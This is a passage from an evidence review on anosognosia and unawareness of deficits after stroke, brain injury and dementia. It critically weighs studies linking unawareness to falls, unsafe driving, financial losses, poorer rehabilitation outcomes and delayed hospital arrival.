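Studies of how accurately patients judge a particular movement avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on whether the patient admits to being paralyzed. Takatori (2009), in *Does assessing error in perceiving postural limits*, compared how far stroke patients in hospital thought they could reach with how far they actually could. Patients who fell repeatedly during their stay misjudged the distance by significantly more. A patient who overestimates their reach can lean too far toward a glass on the bedside table and fall. But poor balance could increase both the misjudgment and the falls.

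In *Can overestimation of walking ability increase the risk of falls*, Morone, Iosa and colleagues (2014) used behavior instead of an estimate, comparing the speed that stroke patients chose over 10 meters with the speed they kept up for six minutes. Patients who chose a short-distance speed they could not sustain fell more often in the year after going home. The ratio of the two speeds was the only predictor retained in the analysis. With a correlation of 0.45, it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the number of falls. Morone and colleagues treat a large difference between the speeds as a sign of overestimation, but it could equally be a sign of poor endurance in someone who knows they will soon be tired.

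### When low perceived risk does no harm

Older people who haven't had a stroke also misjudge their risk of falling, and the consequences are less clear than one might expect. Delbaere, Close and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of disparities between perceived and physiological risk of falling*, followed 500 people aged 70 to 90 in Sydney for a year. They measured physical risk with tests of vision, leg strength, reaction time, sway and the sense of joint position. They measured perceived risk by asking how concerned people were about falling during everyday activities. They counted someone as a faller after one fall that caused an injury or two falls that didn't.

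| Group | Physical risk | Perceived risk | Number of people | Fallers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigorous | Low | Low | 144 | 20% |
| Anxious | Low | High | 54 | 39% |
| Stoic | High | Low | 100 | 34% |
| Aware | High | High | 202 | 41% |

Fewer people fell in the stoic group than in the aware group, although Delbaere and colleagues had expected the stoic group to take risks and fall more. They concluded that the stoic group's low perceived risk was protective, and suggest that people who worry less stay more active and so keep their strength. The stoic group did 2.1 hours of planned exercise a week, compared with 1.3 in the aware group.

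The word "protective" is too strong for this comparison. The difference between 34% and 41% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The aware group also had worse scores on the physical tests, 57% of them had weak thigh muscles (compared with 35% of the stoic group), and more of them took psychotropic drugs, which raise the risk of falling. Forty percent had fallen in the previous year, compared with 15% of the stoic group. Many of these people were probably worried because they were more likely to fall. Perceived risk still predicted falls in the full sample after adjustment for the physical score, but that score cannot capture everything people know about their own bodies.

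Other evidence suggests that such concerns help predict falls. *Perceived Balance Predicts Falls in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Dolan, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 5,446 older Americans living independently, those who reported problems with their balance were more likely to fall the following year. People who report no problem are therefore at lower risk on average, though some of them are mistaken.

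Delbaere and colleagues excluded people diagnosed with dementia, who are more likely to be unaware of a deficit in the clinical sense. But the pattern is similar in people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment who live at home. Among 293 such people, those at high physical risk had about as many falls over a year whether they had little concern or concern that matched their risk, so knowing about their weakness gave no measurable protection. Both groups fell at least twice as often as people who were at low risk and knew it.

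These results do not show that anosognosia is harmless after a stroke. Low concern about falling is not the same as a false belief about ability, since a person can know exactly how weak their legs are and still not worry. The size of the error also differs. An older person who is slightly too confident can usually still walk to the shops, and may benefit from the exercise, whereas a patient with a paralyzed leg who tries to walk to the toilet is likely to fall at once. Even in rehabilitation, some risk is necessary. Yelnik and colleagues point out that forbidding patients to walk alone prevents falls but also deprives them of the practice that improves balance.

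A fall does not reliably correct the belief either. In Sydney, only six of the 34 people in the stoic group who fell during the year became more concerned about falling.

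## Driving and other everyday dangers

Staff on a ward can stop an unaware patient from walking alone, but often nobody can stop the same patient from driving after going home. *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance* (Schlueter, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules in Germany, where the law requires all drivers to judge their own fitness to drive. After a stroke, a doctor usually advises the patient not to drive for three or six months, after which the patient decides whether to start again. Only about 10% of people who return to driving after a stroke take a formal assessment first. In a meta-analysis the paper cites, 46% of stroke patients failed a practical driving test. Untested drivers may fail less often, since doctors are more likely to refer doubtful cases for testing, but some would presumably fail too.

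The situation is similar after other kinds of brain damage. *Driving Behaviors 2–3 Years After Traumatic Brain Injury Rehabilitation* (McKerral, Moreno and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that between 42% and 85% of people with a moderate to severe brain injury return to driving, and that 63% have had no professional evaluation. *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* (Camilleri and Whitehead, 2023) lists the United Kingdom, Australia, China and South Korea among the countries where drivers with dementia must report the diagnosis themselves. In the Netherlands, a neurologist judges whether a patient needs a driving test, but the national testing center finds out only if the patient reports it, according to *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder* (Jacobs, Hart and Roos, 2017). Patients who are unaware of their deficits have little reason to make these reports.

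### Self-ratings and road tests

Schlueter and colleagues tested 12 stroke survivors and 17 healthy older drivers on the road twice, four months apart. The stroke survivors took their first test two months after the stroke. Everyone drove the same 18-kilometer route, which included known accident blackspots, and then rated their own driving from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory). An expert who rode in the car and had no information about the drivers rated them on the same scale. Schlueter and colleagues counted a self-rating as accurate if it was within half a point of the expert's.

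| Group and test | Average self-rating | Average expert rating | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, first test | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Stroke, second test | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Healthy, first test | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Healthy, second test | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The two groups rated themselves about equally well, but at the first test the expert rated the stroke survivors significantly worse. The expert judged four of the 12 stroke survivors unfit to drive at the first test and two at the second, but none of them rated themselves unfit at either.

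Nearly half of the healthy drivers underestimated themselves, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the stroke survivors' overconfidence. At the first test, stroke survivors rated themselves 0.7 points too high on average and healthy drivers 0.6 points too low, so almost half of the 1.3-point gap came from the healthy drivers' underestimates. Most of the stroke survivors judged themselves accurately at both tests.

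The difference between the groups shrank from 1.3 points to 1.0 over the four months, which could easily be due to chance. But with only 29 people, the study could not have detected a gradual recovery of self-assessment. Schlueter and colleagues also recruited 30 patients but analyzed only 12, and some dropped out because they were afraid of the road test. If the most worried patients dropped out, the rest would look more confident than stroke survivors in general.

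The stroke survivors rated their driving too highly on average, but their ratings still carried some information about who drove well. Those whom the expert rated better also tended to rate themselves better (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation among the healthy drivers was only 0.23, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rosenfeld, Goverover and Weiss (2022), in *Self-awareness predicts fitness to drive among adults referred to occupational therapy evaluation*, make a stronger claim for awareness. They used the records of 39 older people at a driving clinic in Israel, where an occupational therapist had judged 23 fit to drive and 16 unfit. They measured awareness by subtracting each person's rating of their own drive from the driving instructor's rating, so a negative score meant overestimation. In a model that also included two measures of processing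 speed, awareness was the only significant predictor. Each extra point of awareness multiplied the odds of being unfit by 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.98). The model as a whole accounted for 96.9% of the variation in fitness.

Such a close fit in such a small sample suggests overfitting. The model had three predictors and only 16 unfit drivers, or about five per predictor, when the usual rule of thumb is ten. The 95% interval for its reaction time estimate runs from almost zero to more than a billion. This tends to happen when the predictors separate the two groups almost perfectly, because the model then cannot reliably estimate how much each one contributes.

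A second problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the awareness score and the fitness decision both depend partly on the instructor's opinion of the same drive. The therapist decided who was fit partly from the road test, which the instructor also scored. On a scale with a maximum of 35, fit drivers rated themselves 30.0 on average after the test and unfit drivers rated themselves 27.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructor gave them 29.1 and 14.3. If all 39 people had given themselves 29 points regardless of how they drove, the awareness score would have predicted fitness just as well as the instructor's rating did.

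The self-ratings are more informative on their own because they show how little an official would learn by asking these people how well they drive. *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities* reports a similar result for people who had lost part of their visual field. Their opinions of their driving were unrelated to their performance in a simulator.

People with Alzheimer's disease vary more in whether they recognize that their driving is unsafe. *Cognitive impairment and driving* (Apolinario, Magaldi and colleagues, 2009) cites a study by Hunt and colleagues in which 38% of the patients who failed a road test still considered themselves safe drivers.

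### From failed tests to crashes

A driver can fail a road test for drifting out of lane or hesitating at a junction without ever crashing. Crashes are also too rare for small studies to compare. In *The use of driver screening tools to predict self-reported crashes and incidents*, 22% of 525 drivers aged 60 and over reported at least one crash in two years. At that rate, only two or three of Schlueter and colleagues' 12 stroke survivors would report a crash in two years.

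Even the effect of dementia on crashes is uncertain. Apolinario and colleagues describe three studies based on caregivers' reports, all of which found that drivers with dementia crashed 2.5 to 8 times as often as other people their age. Of three studies that used state records, only one found a higher rate. State records may miss minor collisions, and people with dementia may drive less or have relatives who limit where they go. Camilleri and Whitehead point out that studies showing fewer crashes in dementia did not account for distance driven. They also mention that drivers with dementia can get lost, a danger that crash statistics leave out. A search for published reports of such cases found 207 articles over ten years, and 32 of the drivers in them were found dead.

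The evidence on driving after traumatic brain injury conflicts in much the same way. Novack, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Crash Risk Following Return to Driving After Moderate-to-Severe TBI*, surveyed 438 people who had returned to driving and found that they reported crashes 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as the general population. But McKerral and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that found no significant difference in collisions between drivers with and without brain injuries when it used objective data.

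McKerral and colleagues compared drivers' own accounts with official records in Quebec. Their participants were 48 people who had passed a driving evaluation after a brain injury, 24 who had kept their licenses after a brain injury without being evaluated, and 90 uninjured drivers. Those who had passed the evaluation reported fewer violations and errors than the uninjured drivers. But the records for the previous two years showed that they had more demerit points and had been in ten serious accidents, compared with one for the injured drivers who weren't evaluated and none for the uninjured.

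Only 71 of the 162 participants let the researchers see their records. Half of those who had passed an evaluation had severe injuries, compared with 8% of those who had not taken one. McKerral and colleagues suggest that reduced self-awareness may explain why the drivers' accounts differed from the records. But they did not measure awareness, and someone who had forgotten an offense or preferred not to mention it would have given the same answers.

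Two studies connect drivers' opinions of themselves with crashes. Novack and colleagues found an association between perceived driving skill and having crashed, but they asked about both in the same survey, so a crash could have changed the driver's opinion. Schlueter, Austerschmidt and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Overestimation of on-road driving performance is associated with reduced driving safety* by recording accidents after the road test. They tested 59 healthy older drivers, 25% of whom overestimated their performance. The overestimators later had more near misses and more minor accidents that were their own fault.

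The overestimators in the 2023 study also drove worse during the test and scored lower on some of the mental abilities that driving requires. Poor driving could therefore have caused their accidents, whatever they thought of their driving. Poor driving would also have made them more likely to count as overestimators, for the same reason as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study. None of these studies compares equally poor drivers who differ only in whether they know they drive poorly.

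### Drivers who restrict themselves

People who know about a deficit could avoid crashes by adapting to it, even if their driving skills do not improve. *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools for assessing fitness to drive* gives examples for people with brain injuries. Someone who tires easily can take breaks, someone with slow reactions can slow down, and someone who cannot concentrate for long can avoid rush hour. In research that McKerral and colleagues cite, 41% of people with a traumatic brain injury said they drove more slowly than before the injury, 38% avoided busy traffic and 25% avoided driving at night.

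Electronic recorders in cars show that people with mild cognitive impairment also cut back on driving. HealthDay's *Declines in Driving Frequency, Complexity Seen for Drivers With Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2025) describes a study that followed 298 older drivers for up to 40 months. The 56 with the impairment came to drive less often, over a smaller area and on less complex trips. The recorders cannot show whether these drivers chose to cut back or gave in to worried relatives. *Metacognitive Awareness of Older Adult Drivers with Mild Cognitive Impairment* cites evidence that people with poorer self-awareness restrict their driving less, which is what we would expect if the choice is partly theirs.

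In Schlueter and colleagues' 2023 study, drivers who overestimated their ability covered less distance each year than the others but still had more near misses and minor accidents. They may have had fewer reasons to go out, or too little practice.

Whether people stop driving depends on their circumstances as well as their awareness. Apolinario and colleagues report that people with cognitive impairment are more likely to have stopped if someone else in the household can drive, and more likely to continue if they live outside cities. Someone on a remote farm may understand the risk and still drive, so continuing to drive is weak evidence of unawareness.

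Few people with dementia plan for when they will have to stop driving. In one group that Apolinario and colleagues describe, 9% had made such plans, although 47% had completed an advance directive for medical care. Other people often prompt the decision to stop. Camilleri and Whitehead cite a study in which patients made the decision themselves in 40% of cases, followed relatives' advice in 29% and followed doctors' advice in 25%.

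Relatives and doctors can also misjudge a patient's driving. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study of 75 people with Alzheimer's disease in which the opinions of spouses and clinicians predicted performance on the road poorly, while those of adult children predicted it better. A husband who has not driven for years may depend on his wife's driving and so have a reason to think well of it. If patient and spouse are both too optimistic, a discrepancy score based on their ratings will not reveal the patient's overconfidence.

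### Dangerous behavior in Alzheimer's disease

Driving was one of several dangers that Starkstein and colleagues (2007) studied in *Insight and danger in Alzheimer's disease*. They asked caregivers how often 278 patients had put themselves in dangerous situations or done something dangerous. In the month before the assessment, 16% of the patients had done so, compared with one of 45 healthy people of similar age (2%). Patients with anosognosia had about three times the risk of the other patients. Dangerous behavior was not significantly associated with age or depression.

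Studies of awareness in dementia often use discrepancy scores based on a caregiver's answers, as *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* explains. If the same caregiver also reports on dangerous behavior, an anxious one may rate the patient's abilities as worse and notice more incidents. Low awareness scores and reported incidents would then be correlated even if awareness had no effect. Anosognosia becomes much more common as dementia progresses, so severity could also account for part of the threefold difference.

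Close supervision at home could hide some of the danger, as it can on a hospital ward, but it is costly. *What are the neural correlates* describes a two-year study of 221 patients in which anosognosia added more than €300 a month to the cost of informal care, after adjustment for the severity of dementia and other factors. Unawareness may therefore do some of its harm by taking up caregivers' time instead of causing accidents.

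### Money

Money is a useful test case because surveys can record both who makes a household's financial decisions and how its wealth changes. In *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024) analyzed data on 16,270 Americans aged 50 to 80 who handled their households' finances. The data came from a national survey that interviewed people every two years, and covered 1998 to 2014.

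At each interview, participants said whether their memory was better, the same or worse than at the previous one. They then heard ten words and tried to recall them immediately and again a few minutes later, for a score out of 20. Mazzonna and Peracchi counted a drop of 20% or more between interviews as a severe memory loss. In 77% of these cases, the person had said their memory was the same or better, so the researchers classed them as unaware.

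They then estimated, in 2014 dollars, how much each group's wealth changed over the two years compared with similar people who neither had severe memory loss nor thought they did.

| Group | Unaware | Aware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | −$31,100 | −$5,400 | −$25,700 |
| Wealthiest quarter | −$52,000 | +$40,900 | −$93,000 |
| Recently bought or sold stocks (financial wealth only) | −$57,600 | +$22,700 | −$80,300 |

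The overall difference of $25,700 (95% interval roughly $5,000 to $47,000) is 6.8% of average household wealth. The two larger differences are less reliable than they look, because they depend partly on apparent gains among the few people who were aware, which could be due to chance. The losses among unaware people are statistically clearer. Among those who started with some financial wealth, stocks and investment funds accounted for about 55% of the financial wealth lost.

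Unawareness can cost a household money only if the unaware person makes the financial decisions. Mazzonna and Peracchi checked this by repeating the comparison for people who did not handle their household's finances. In this group, unaware people lost about $7,900 more than aware people, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the equivalent analysis of people who did handle the finances, the difference was $22,800. We would expect this pattern if bad decisions caused the losses, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be the same.

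Mazzonna and Peracchi tested several other explanations. One was that losing money might cause stress and so impair memory, but losses they predicted from general market movements did not make severe memory loss more likely. Unaware people did not spend more on medical care, give more to their children or expect to die sooner. The data do not record why people lost money, so Mazzonna and Peracchi could not separate bad investments from fraud. They acknowledge that some unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain the result.

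The measure of unawareness is also crude. People who had a severe memory loss had an average score of 11.7 at the previous interview, compared with 10.4 for the full sample. Fewer than 9% of them had another severe loss in the next two years, compared with a rate of 28% among people who had not just had one. One would expect both results if many of the drops in score came from people doing unusually well at one interview and normally at the next. Some of the people classed as unaware were therefore probably right that their memory had not changed, and 77% is likely to be an overestimate. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a link with wealth, not create one.

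In a further check, Mazzonna and Peracchi replaced the 20% cut-off with the change in the memory score itself. People with larger drops in their scores still lost more money, but whether they had noticed a decline made no significant difference. Awareness mattered again only when the analysis allowed its effect to vary with the size of the drop, and then only for people with the largest drops. The evidence that memory loss costs older people money is therefore stronger than the evidence that being unaware of it does.

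## Recovery and rehabilitation

Unawareness may also harm patients slowly, by reducing what they gain from therapy. Rehabilitation after a stroke or brain injury consists largely of practice, and therapists are present for only part of it. Recovery therefore depends partly on what patients choose to do on their own, which depends on what they think is wrong with them.

### How unawareness could slow recovery

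A roofer with a weak left arm and leg may expect to be back at work next week. Some patients like him refuse therapy outright. Even if he attends every session, he has little reason to accept a goal such as getting from the bed to a wheelchair without help, or to repeat exercises for a leg he thinks is fine. He is unlikely to bother learning to dress with one hand. On the ward he may lock the wheelchair's brakes because a therapist reminds him, then stop locking them at home because he never saw the need.

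In *Impaired awareness and employment outcome after traumatic brain injury*, Sherer, Bergloff and colleagues (1998) describe it as a hypothesis that patients unaware of their deficits are less motivated and choose unsuitable long-term goals. *Self-Awareness in Survivors of an Acquired Brain Injury* adds that people with low awareness make less use of workarounds, such as a notebook for someone with a poor memory.

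Di Somma (2022), in *The Impact of Impaired Self-Awareness on the Assessment of Fatigue and Rehabilitation*, reviewed 16 studies of the steps between self-awareness and the outcome of rehabilitation. The evidence on goals is mixed. In a study of 63 outpatients with brain injuries, awareness accounted for 32% of the variation in how well they set goals for their rehabilitation, but only 4% of the variation in how well they set goals in short experimental tasks. A second study of 35 outpatients found that those with poor awareness took longer to choose goals, but their goals reflected their own priorities as much as other patients' goals did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a goal can matter to a patient and still be unrealistic. The second study also included only people whose unawareness was mild.

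Unawareness is more consistently linked to poor cooperation with treatment. The link appeared among 24 inpatients with traumatic brain injuries and again among 86 outpatients with various brain injuries. In the outpatient study, awareness and a good relationship with the therapist each improved the other, so it is hard to say which made patients cooperate.

In a study of 55 inpatients with traumatic brain injuries, the more aware patients were more motivated to change, but their outcomes were no better. This is evidence against the proposal that awareness improves outcomes by motivating patients to practice. Greater motivation may not have led to more practice, or practice may have mattered less than the severity of the injury.

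### Outcomes after stroke

Three papers by an Israeli group compare outcomes for stroke patients who were aware of their deficits and those who were not. In *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation*, the researchers interviewed patients and had them choose between one-handed and two-handed tasks. In *Awareness of deficits in stroke rehabilitation* (2002), Hartman-Maeir, Soroker and colleagues checked patients' accounts of their deficits against neurological and cognitive tests. In *Awareness of disabilities in stroke rehabilitation* (2003), patients and therapists separately rated how much help the patient needed with movement and self-care.

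| Paper | Patients | When researchers measured unawareness | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation* | 46 with paralysis (29 right-hemisphere, 17 left-hemisphere) | About a month after the stroke | Unaware patients did not retain safety measures at discharge, and needed help with everyday activities at follow-up |
| Hartman-Maeir and colleagues | 60 with a first stroke (36 right, 24 left) | Admission | Unawareness predicted worse movement and self-care at discharge, but only in the right-hemisphere group |
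| *Awareness of disabilities in stroke rehabilitation* | 60 with a first stroke (36 right, 24 left) | Admission and discharge | Unawareness at admission did not predict function; unawareness at discharge predicted a lower level of activity a year after the stroke |

The two later papers probably describe the same 60 people, since their counts of patients with left- and right-hemisphere damage match. The 46 patients in the first paper could be among them. The three papers therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

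The safety finding is the most direct evidence that unaware patients fail to carry safe habits home, but it depends on few people. The paper's rates of anosognosia correspond to eight patients with right-hemisphere damage and four with left-hemisphere damage.

If the two later papers describe the same patients, their different results for unawareness at admission must come from how they measured it. Hartman-Maeir and colleagues used a total score covering movement, sensation and cognition. Few patients were unaware of problems with movement or sensation, and many more were unaware of cognitive ones, so the result for the total score may mainly concern patients who don't know that their memory or attention is poor. The ratings in the 2003 paper covered only movement and self-care.

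By those ratings, 44 of 60 patients were unaware at admission and 24 of 57 at discharge. Some of the 44 may not have tried to bathe or dress since the stroke. Only unawareness at discharge predicted activity a year after the stroke, and it did so even after adjustment for the patient's initial level of disability. This may be because a patient who still overestimates their abilities after weeks of practice has ignored or forgotten a lot of evidence.

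### The Melbourne study

*When stroke survivors' self-ratings are inconsistent with the ratings of others* (Cameron, Ponsford and colleagues, 2024) studied 45 patients on two rehabilitation wards in Melbourne and followed up 38 of them about four months after discharge. Each patient and their occupational therapist separately rated 30 of the patient's abilities from 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"). The researchers added up the sizes of the differences, for a possible total of 0 to 120. The average was 35, and all but two patients overestimated themselves on at least as many items as they underestimated.

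In hospital, the gap was wider in patients who needed more help with functional cognition, the thinking and communication that daily life requires. It was also wider in those who scored worse on a cognitive test, engaged less in rehabilitation, had their stroke longer ago, or made less use of unhelpful coping strategies such as wishful thinking. It was not significantly related to the severity, type or side of the stroke, or to physical independence, education, depression or anxiety.

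Cameron and colleagues suggest that poor engagement may be how unawareness leads to worse outcomes, but their figures give this little support. When they analyzed engagement alone, each extra point on its 30-point scale was associated with a gap 1.5 points narrower. When they analyzed all 16 variables together, the figure fell to 0.07 points, and only functional cognition remained statistically significant. A second method, less sensitive to overlap between variables, kept engagement in the model but gave it a small weight. Patients with poor cognition may be both less aware and less engaged, although a sample of 45 is too small to rule out a moderate link between awareness and engagement.

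A wide gap in hospital predicted several problems four months after discharge, even after adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity. For every 20 points of gap, patients scored about 4 points worse on a 32-point scale of restrictions on work, social life and other activities. The burden was about 8 points higher on an 88-point scale for the relative or friend closest to them, who was also more depressed and anxious. Patients with a wider gap also had worse functional cognition. The gap did not predict physical independence, admission to a care home, or the patients' own mood or quality of life.

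These later results do not account for how poor the patients' cognition already was in hospital, which could explain much of the difference. The link between awareness and functional cognition in hospital has the same weakness as Rosenfeld and colleagues' driving study: one therapist's ratings went into both scores.

### Death, independence and work

In a much larger study, *Frequency, Determinants, and Consequences of Anosognosia in Acute Stroke* (1996), Pedersen, Jørgensen and colleagues tested 566 consecutive patients on admission and found anosognosia in 21%. They used regression to separate the effect of anosognosia from that of stroke severity. Anosognosia predicted a score 11.5 points lower at discharge on the Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of independence in basic activities, and 4.4 times the likelihood of dying in hospital. Survivors with anosognosia were also less likely to go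 on to live independently.

The higher death rate is a reason to doubt that unawareness explains the other results. A false belief seems unlikely to more than quadruple the likelihood of death, even if it may lead patients to go to hospital late. Anosognosia is more probably a sign of brain damage that the severity score does not fully capture, and the same damage could also make patients less independent.

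Employment is a common measure of long-term success after traumatic brain injury. Sherer and colleagues recorded seven possible predictors of employment for 66 people in a rehabilitation program, and found that those with more accurate self-awareness were more likely to have good employment outcomes later. Kelley, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Self-awareness and neurobehavioral outcomes*, contacted 62 people between 5 and 16 years after their rehabilitation. Those who were more aware of their cognitive deficits were more likely to have a job, even when the analysis adjusted for injury severity.

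Kelley and colleagues measured awareness and employment at the same time, so working could have improved awareness by giving people daily reminders of what they find difficult. The earlier study avoids this problem because employment came after the assessment, but awareness may also influence other people's decisions. In research summarized by the Brain Injury Association of America's *The effects of early impaired self awareness after traumatic brain injury*, patients with more accurate awareness were more likely to leave rehabilitation rated "employable". If such ratings affect who gets help finding work, more aware patients could get jobs more often even if they are no better at the work.

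Small errors of self-assessment may not matter. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (Prigatano and Sherer, 2020) describes a study of inpatients who answered a 17-item questionnaire about changes in their abilities. Patients whose totals differed from the clinician's by 20 to 29 points were less likely to have a good outcome at discharge, and a gap above 29 strongly predicted a poor one. Fewer than a quarter of the patients were in the worst categories. We would expect this if an overestimate does harm only once it is large enough to change what the patient does.

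In *The association between awareness deficits and rehabilitation outcome following acquired brain injury*, Ownsworth and Clare (2006) asked whether patients need awareness of their deficits to benefit from rehabilitation. They found 12 studies that had measured awareness from the start and followed patients over time. More aware patients did better in four of the studies, while six gave partial support for this link and two gave none. Awareness is often associated with better outcomes, but some patients evidently make progress without knowing what is wrong with them.

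### Severity, neglect and cognition

Differences in the measured severity of the stroke or injury do not seem to fully explain the association. It remained after adjustment for severity in the Melbourne study and in Kelley and colleagues' study of employment.

Neglect is a stronger alternative explanation for poor recovery in patients with anosognosia. *Hemispatial neglect* reports that 48% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes had neglect, that anosognosia was more common in those patients, and that neglect predicted poor outcomes better than overall severity did. However, Kim and colleagues cite research in which anosognosia predicted worse recovery after adjustment for both severity and neglect.

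A comparison of 30 patients with left-sided paralysis better separates the effects of neglect and anosognosia. All of them had neglect, but only 15 also had anosognosia. Both groups started rehabilitation with similar scores for movement and self-care, but the group with anosognosia finished with significantly lower scores. Neglect alone cannot easily explain that difference. The Israeli study provides similar evidence, since its four unaware patients with left-hemisphere damage had no attention deficits but still had problems with safety and independence.

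General cognition is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the comparison of 30 patients, those with anosognosia had lower cognitive scores at the start. Hartman-Maeir and colleagues found that unawareness predicted movement and self-care even after accounting for the cognitive variables they measured, but not in patients with left-hemisphere damage. A patient who cannot remember earlier therapy sessions will learn less from the next one, whether or not they know their leg is weak, and the same memory problem may stop them learning that it is.

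The timing of recovery is another argument against a direct effect. Jehkonen (2000), in *Unawareness of deficits after right hemisphere stroke*, followed 57 patients for a year and found that unawareness of paralysis had disappeared by three months. Jehkonen concluded that it could hardly be a direct cause of poor long-term recovery, but might accompany more lasting disorders that are. This is reasonable for patients who become aware quickly, but three months is long enough to miss a lot of practice, and the effects could last. Unawareness also does not always disappear so soon. *Unawareness of deficit in acute stroke* puts the rate of persistent anosognosia for hemiplegia at 10% to 17%.

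### Whether restoring awareness improves function

The best test would be to restore awareness in randomly chosen patients and see whether they became more independent than the others. In March 2025, Kim and colleagues searched for treatment studies of anosognosia for hemiplegia and found nine, with 24 patients in total and no randomized trials. The results they list concern awareness and neglect, not whether patients could walk, dress or live more independently.

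In three studies, patients watched videos of themselves. One recovered awareness of their deficits at once and permanently, two improved, and a fourth improved dramatically but relapsed. In another study, awareness improved in four people who attempted actions they could not perform and analyzed why they had failed. Treatments that stimulate the balance organs or the brain had mostly temporary effects.

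Patients often recover awareness without treatment, so improvement in one newly paralyzed patient is weak evidence that a treatment worked. The evidence for error training is stronger in this respect because its four patients had had their strokes long before the training. Case reports also make treatments look more effective than they are if doctors are less likely to write up failures.

One patient's neglect improved with prism glasses, which treat neglect by shifting the visual field sideways, but the patient's anosognosia did not change. Another treatment might therefore restore awareness without improving neglect, and researchers could then test the effect of awareness by itself.

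### The emotional cost of awareness

Even if awareness helps patients recover, it may also make them unhappy. *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* (Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues, 2025) compared the moods of 60 patients in Rome who had moderate to severe brain injuries.

| Group | Patients | Average depression score (0 to 63) | Average current anxiety score (20 to 80) |
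|---|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | 17 | 6.6 | 32.1 |
| High awareness, severe or moderately severe disability | 15 | 12.6 | 44.5 |
| High awareness, moderate disability or less | 28 | 10.3 | 36.6 |

On these scales, 10 to 16 indicates mild depression, and 40 is the threshold for pathological anxiety. The aware patients were therefore mildly depressed on average, and only the more disabled of them reached the anxiety threshold. The differences between the first and third groups are statistically weak. They are significant only because the researchers tested for a difference solely in the direction they had predicted.

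The scores come from patients' own answers, and people who underreport their disabilities might underreport their sadness too. But in Kelley and colleagues' study, people with brain injuries underreported their neurological symptoms while rating their emotional distress about the same as their relatives did. The patients were also more satisfied with life when they believed they were functioning well, although their relatives often disagreed.

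The Melbourne results seem to contradict this. Four months after discharge, stroke survivors whose ratings differed more from those of a relative or friend were more depressed and anxious, not less. However, the researchers counted underestimates as well as overestimates, and six of the 38 survivors mostly underestimated themselves. A depressed person who underestimates their abilities could therefore have as wide a gap as someone with anosognosia who overestimates them.

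None of this shows that becoming aware of deficits will make a patient depressed, but Ownsworth and Clare advise clinicians to consider possible adverse effects before trying to increase awareness. The depression and anxiety among relatives and friends in Melbourne suggest that people close to an unaware patient can still be distressed. Bandiera and colleagues regard anxiety and depression in newly aware patients as adaptive reactions to the injury, and recommend treating unawareness first, then offering psychological support.

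### Unawareness and denial

Some patients overestimate their abilities because the truth is painful, not because brain damage prevents them from recognizing it. Prigatano and Sherer call this denial of disability and distinguish it from neurological unawareness. When a clinician points out a memory problem, an unaware patient tends to look puzzled or indifferent. A patient in denial may get angry, call the test unfair, insist that the problem doesn't affect their work, or try to end the conversation.

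A study of 78 Dutch patients with traumatic brain injuries supports distinguishing unawareness of deficits from denial. Clinicians' ratings of unawareness rose with the severity of the injury (correlations of 0.3 to 0.4), but their ratings of denial did not. Patients with higher denial ratings also reported slightly less anxiety, as one would expect if denial protects against it.

Unawareness and denial may need nearly opposite treatment. For unawareness, Prigatano and Sherer recommend tasks that patients care about but overestimate their ability to do. The patient predicts how the task will go and compares the prediction with the result, and the therapist then suggests a workaround. They warn that arguing does not work. For denial, they advise therapists to avoid tasks that expose the deficit, and to address the patient's distress and defensiveness before discussing limitations. This advice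 comes largely from clinical experience, and they knew of no study that had related denial to rehabilitation outcomes.

A discrepancy score does not distinguish unawareness from denial, because patients with either condition rate themselves too highly. Studies that rely on such scores may therefore group together patients who would respond differently to the same treatment. Katz, Fleming and colleagues report in *Unawareness and/or denial of disability* that the two conditions occur together more often than separately. When a patient has both, a therapist may have to relieve the patient's anxiety before presenting evidence of their deficits, which is likely to provoke it.

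## Refusing help and treatment

Rehabilitation can help only patients who have reached a hospital and accepted treatment. Someone having a stroke has to call an ambulance within hours, unless another person does. The patient may later have to agree to a drug, wait for a nurse before getting out of bed, or let a care worker into the house. People who believe nothing is wrong have little reason to do any of this, but people also refuse help for reasons unrelated to unawareness.

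### Calling an ambulance

Drugs that dissolve a clot in the brain become less useful within hours of a stroke. Fladt, Meier and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons for Prehospital Delay in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, cite estimates that doctors prevent one disability for every 4 patients they treat within 1.5 hours of the stroke's onset, but only one for every 14 they treat between 3 and 4.5 hours after it.

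Strokes in the right hemisphere cause unawareness more often than those in the left, so neurologists have long suspected that patients with right-hemisphere strokes reach hospital later. HealthDay's *Right-Brain Strokes Often Missed* (2005) describes two studies that seemed to confirm this. In a review of more than 20,000 patients in Germany, Foerch and colleagues found that those with left-hemisphere strokes were more likely to arrive within three hours. In a Canadian study of 990 patients, Di Legge and colleagues found that those with right-hemisphere strokes were 45% less likely to receive a clot-dissolving drug. Vladimir Hachinski, one of the Canadian researchers, told HealthDay that these patients delay because it doesn't occur to them that something is wrong.

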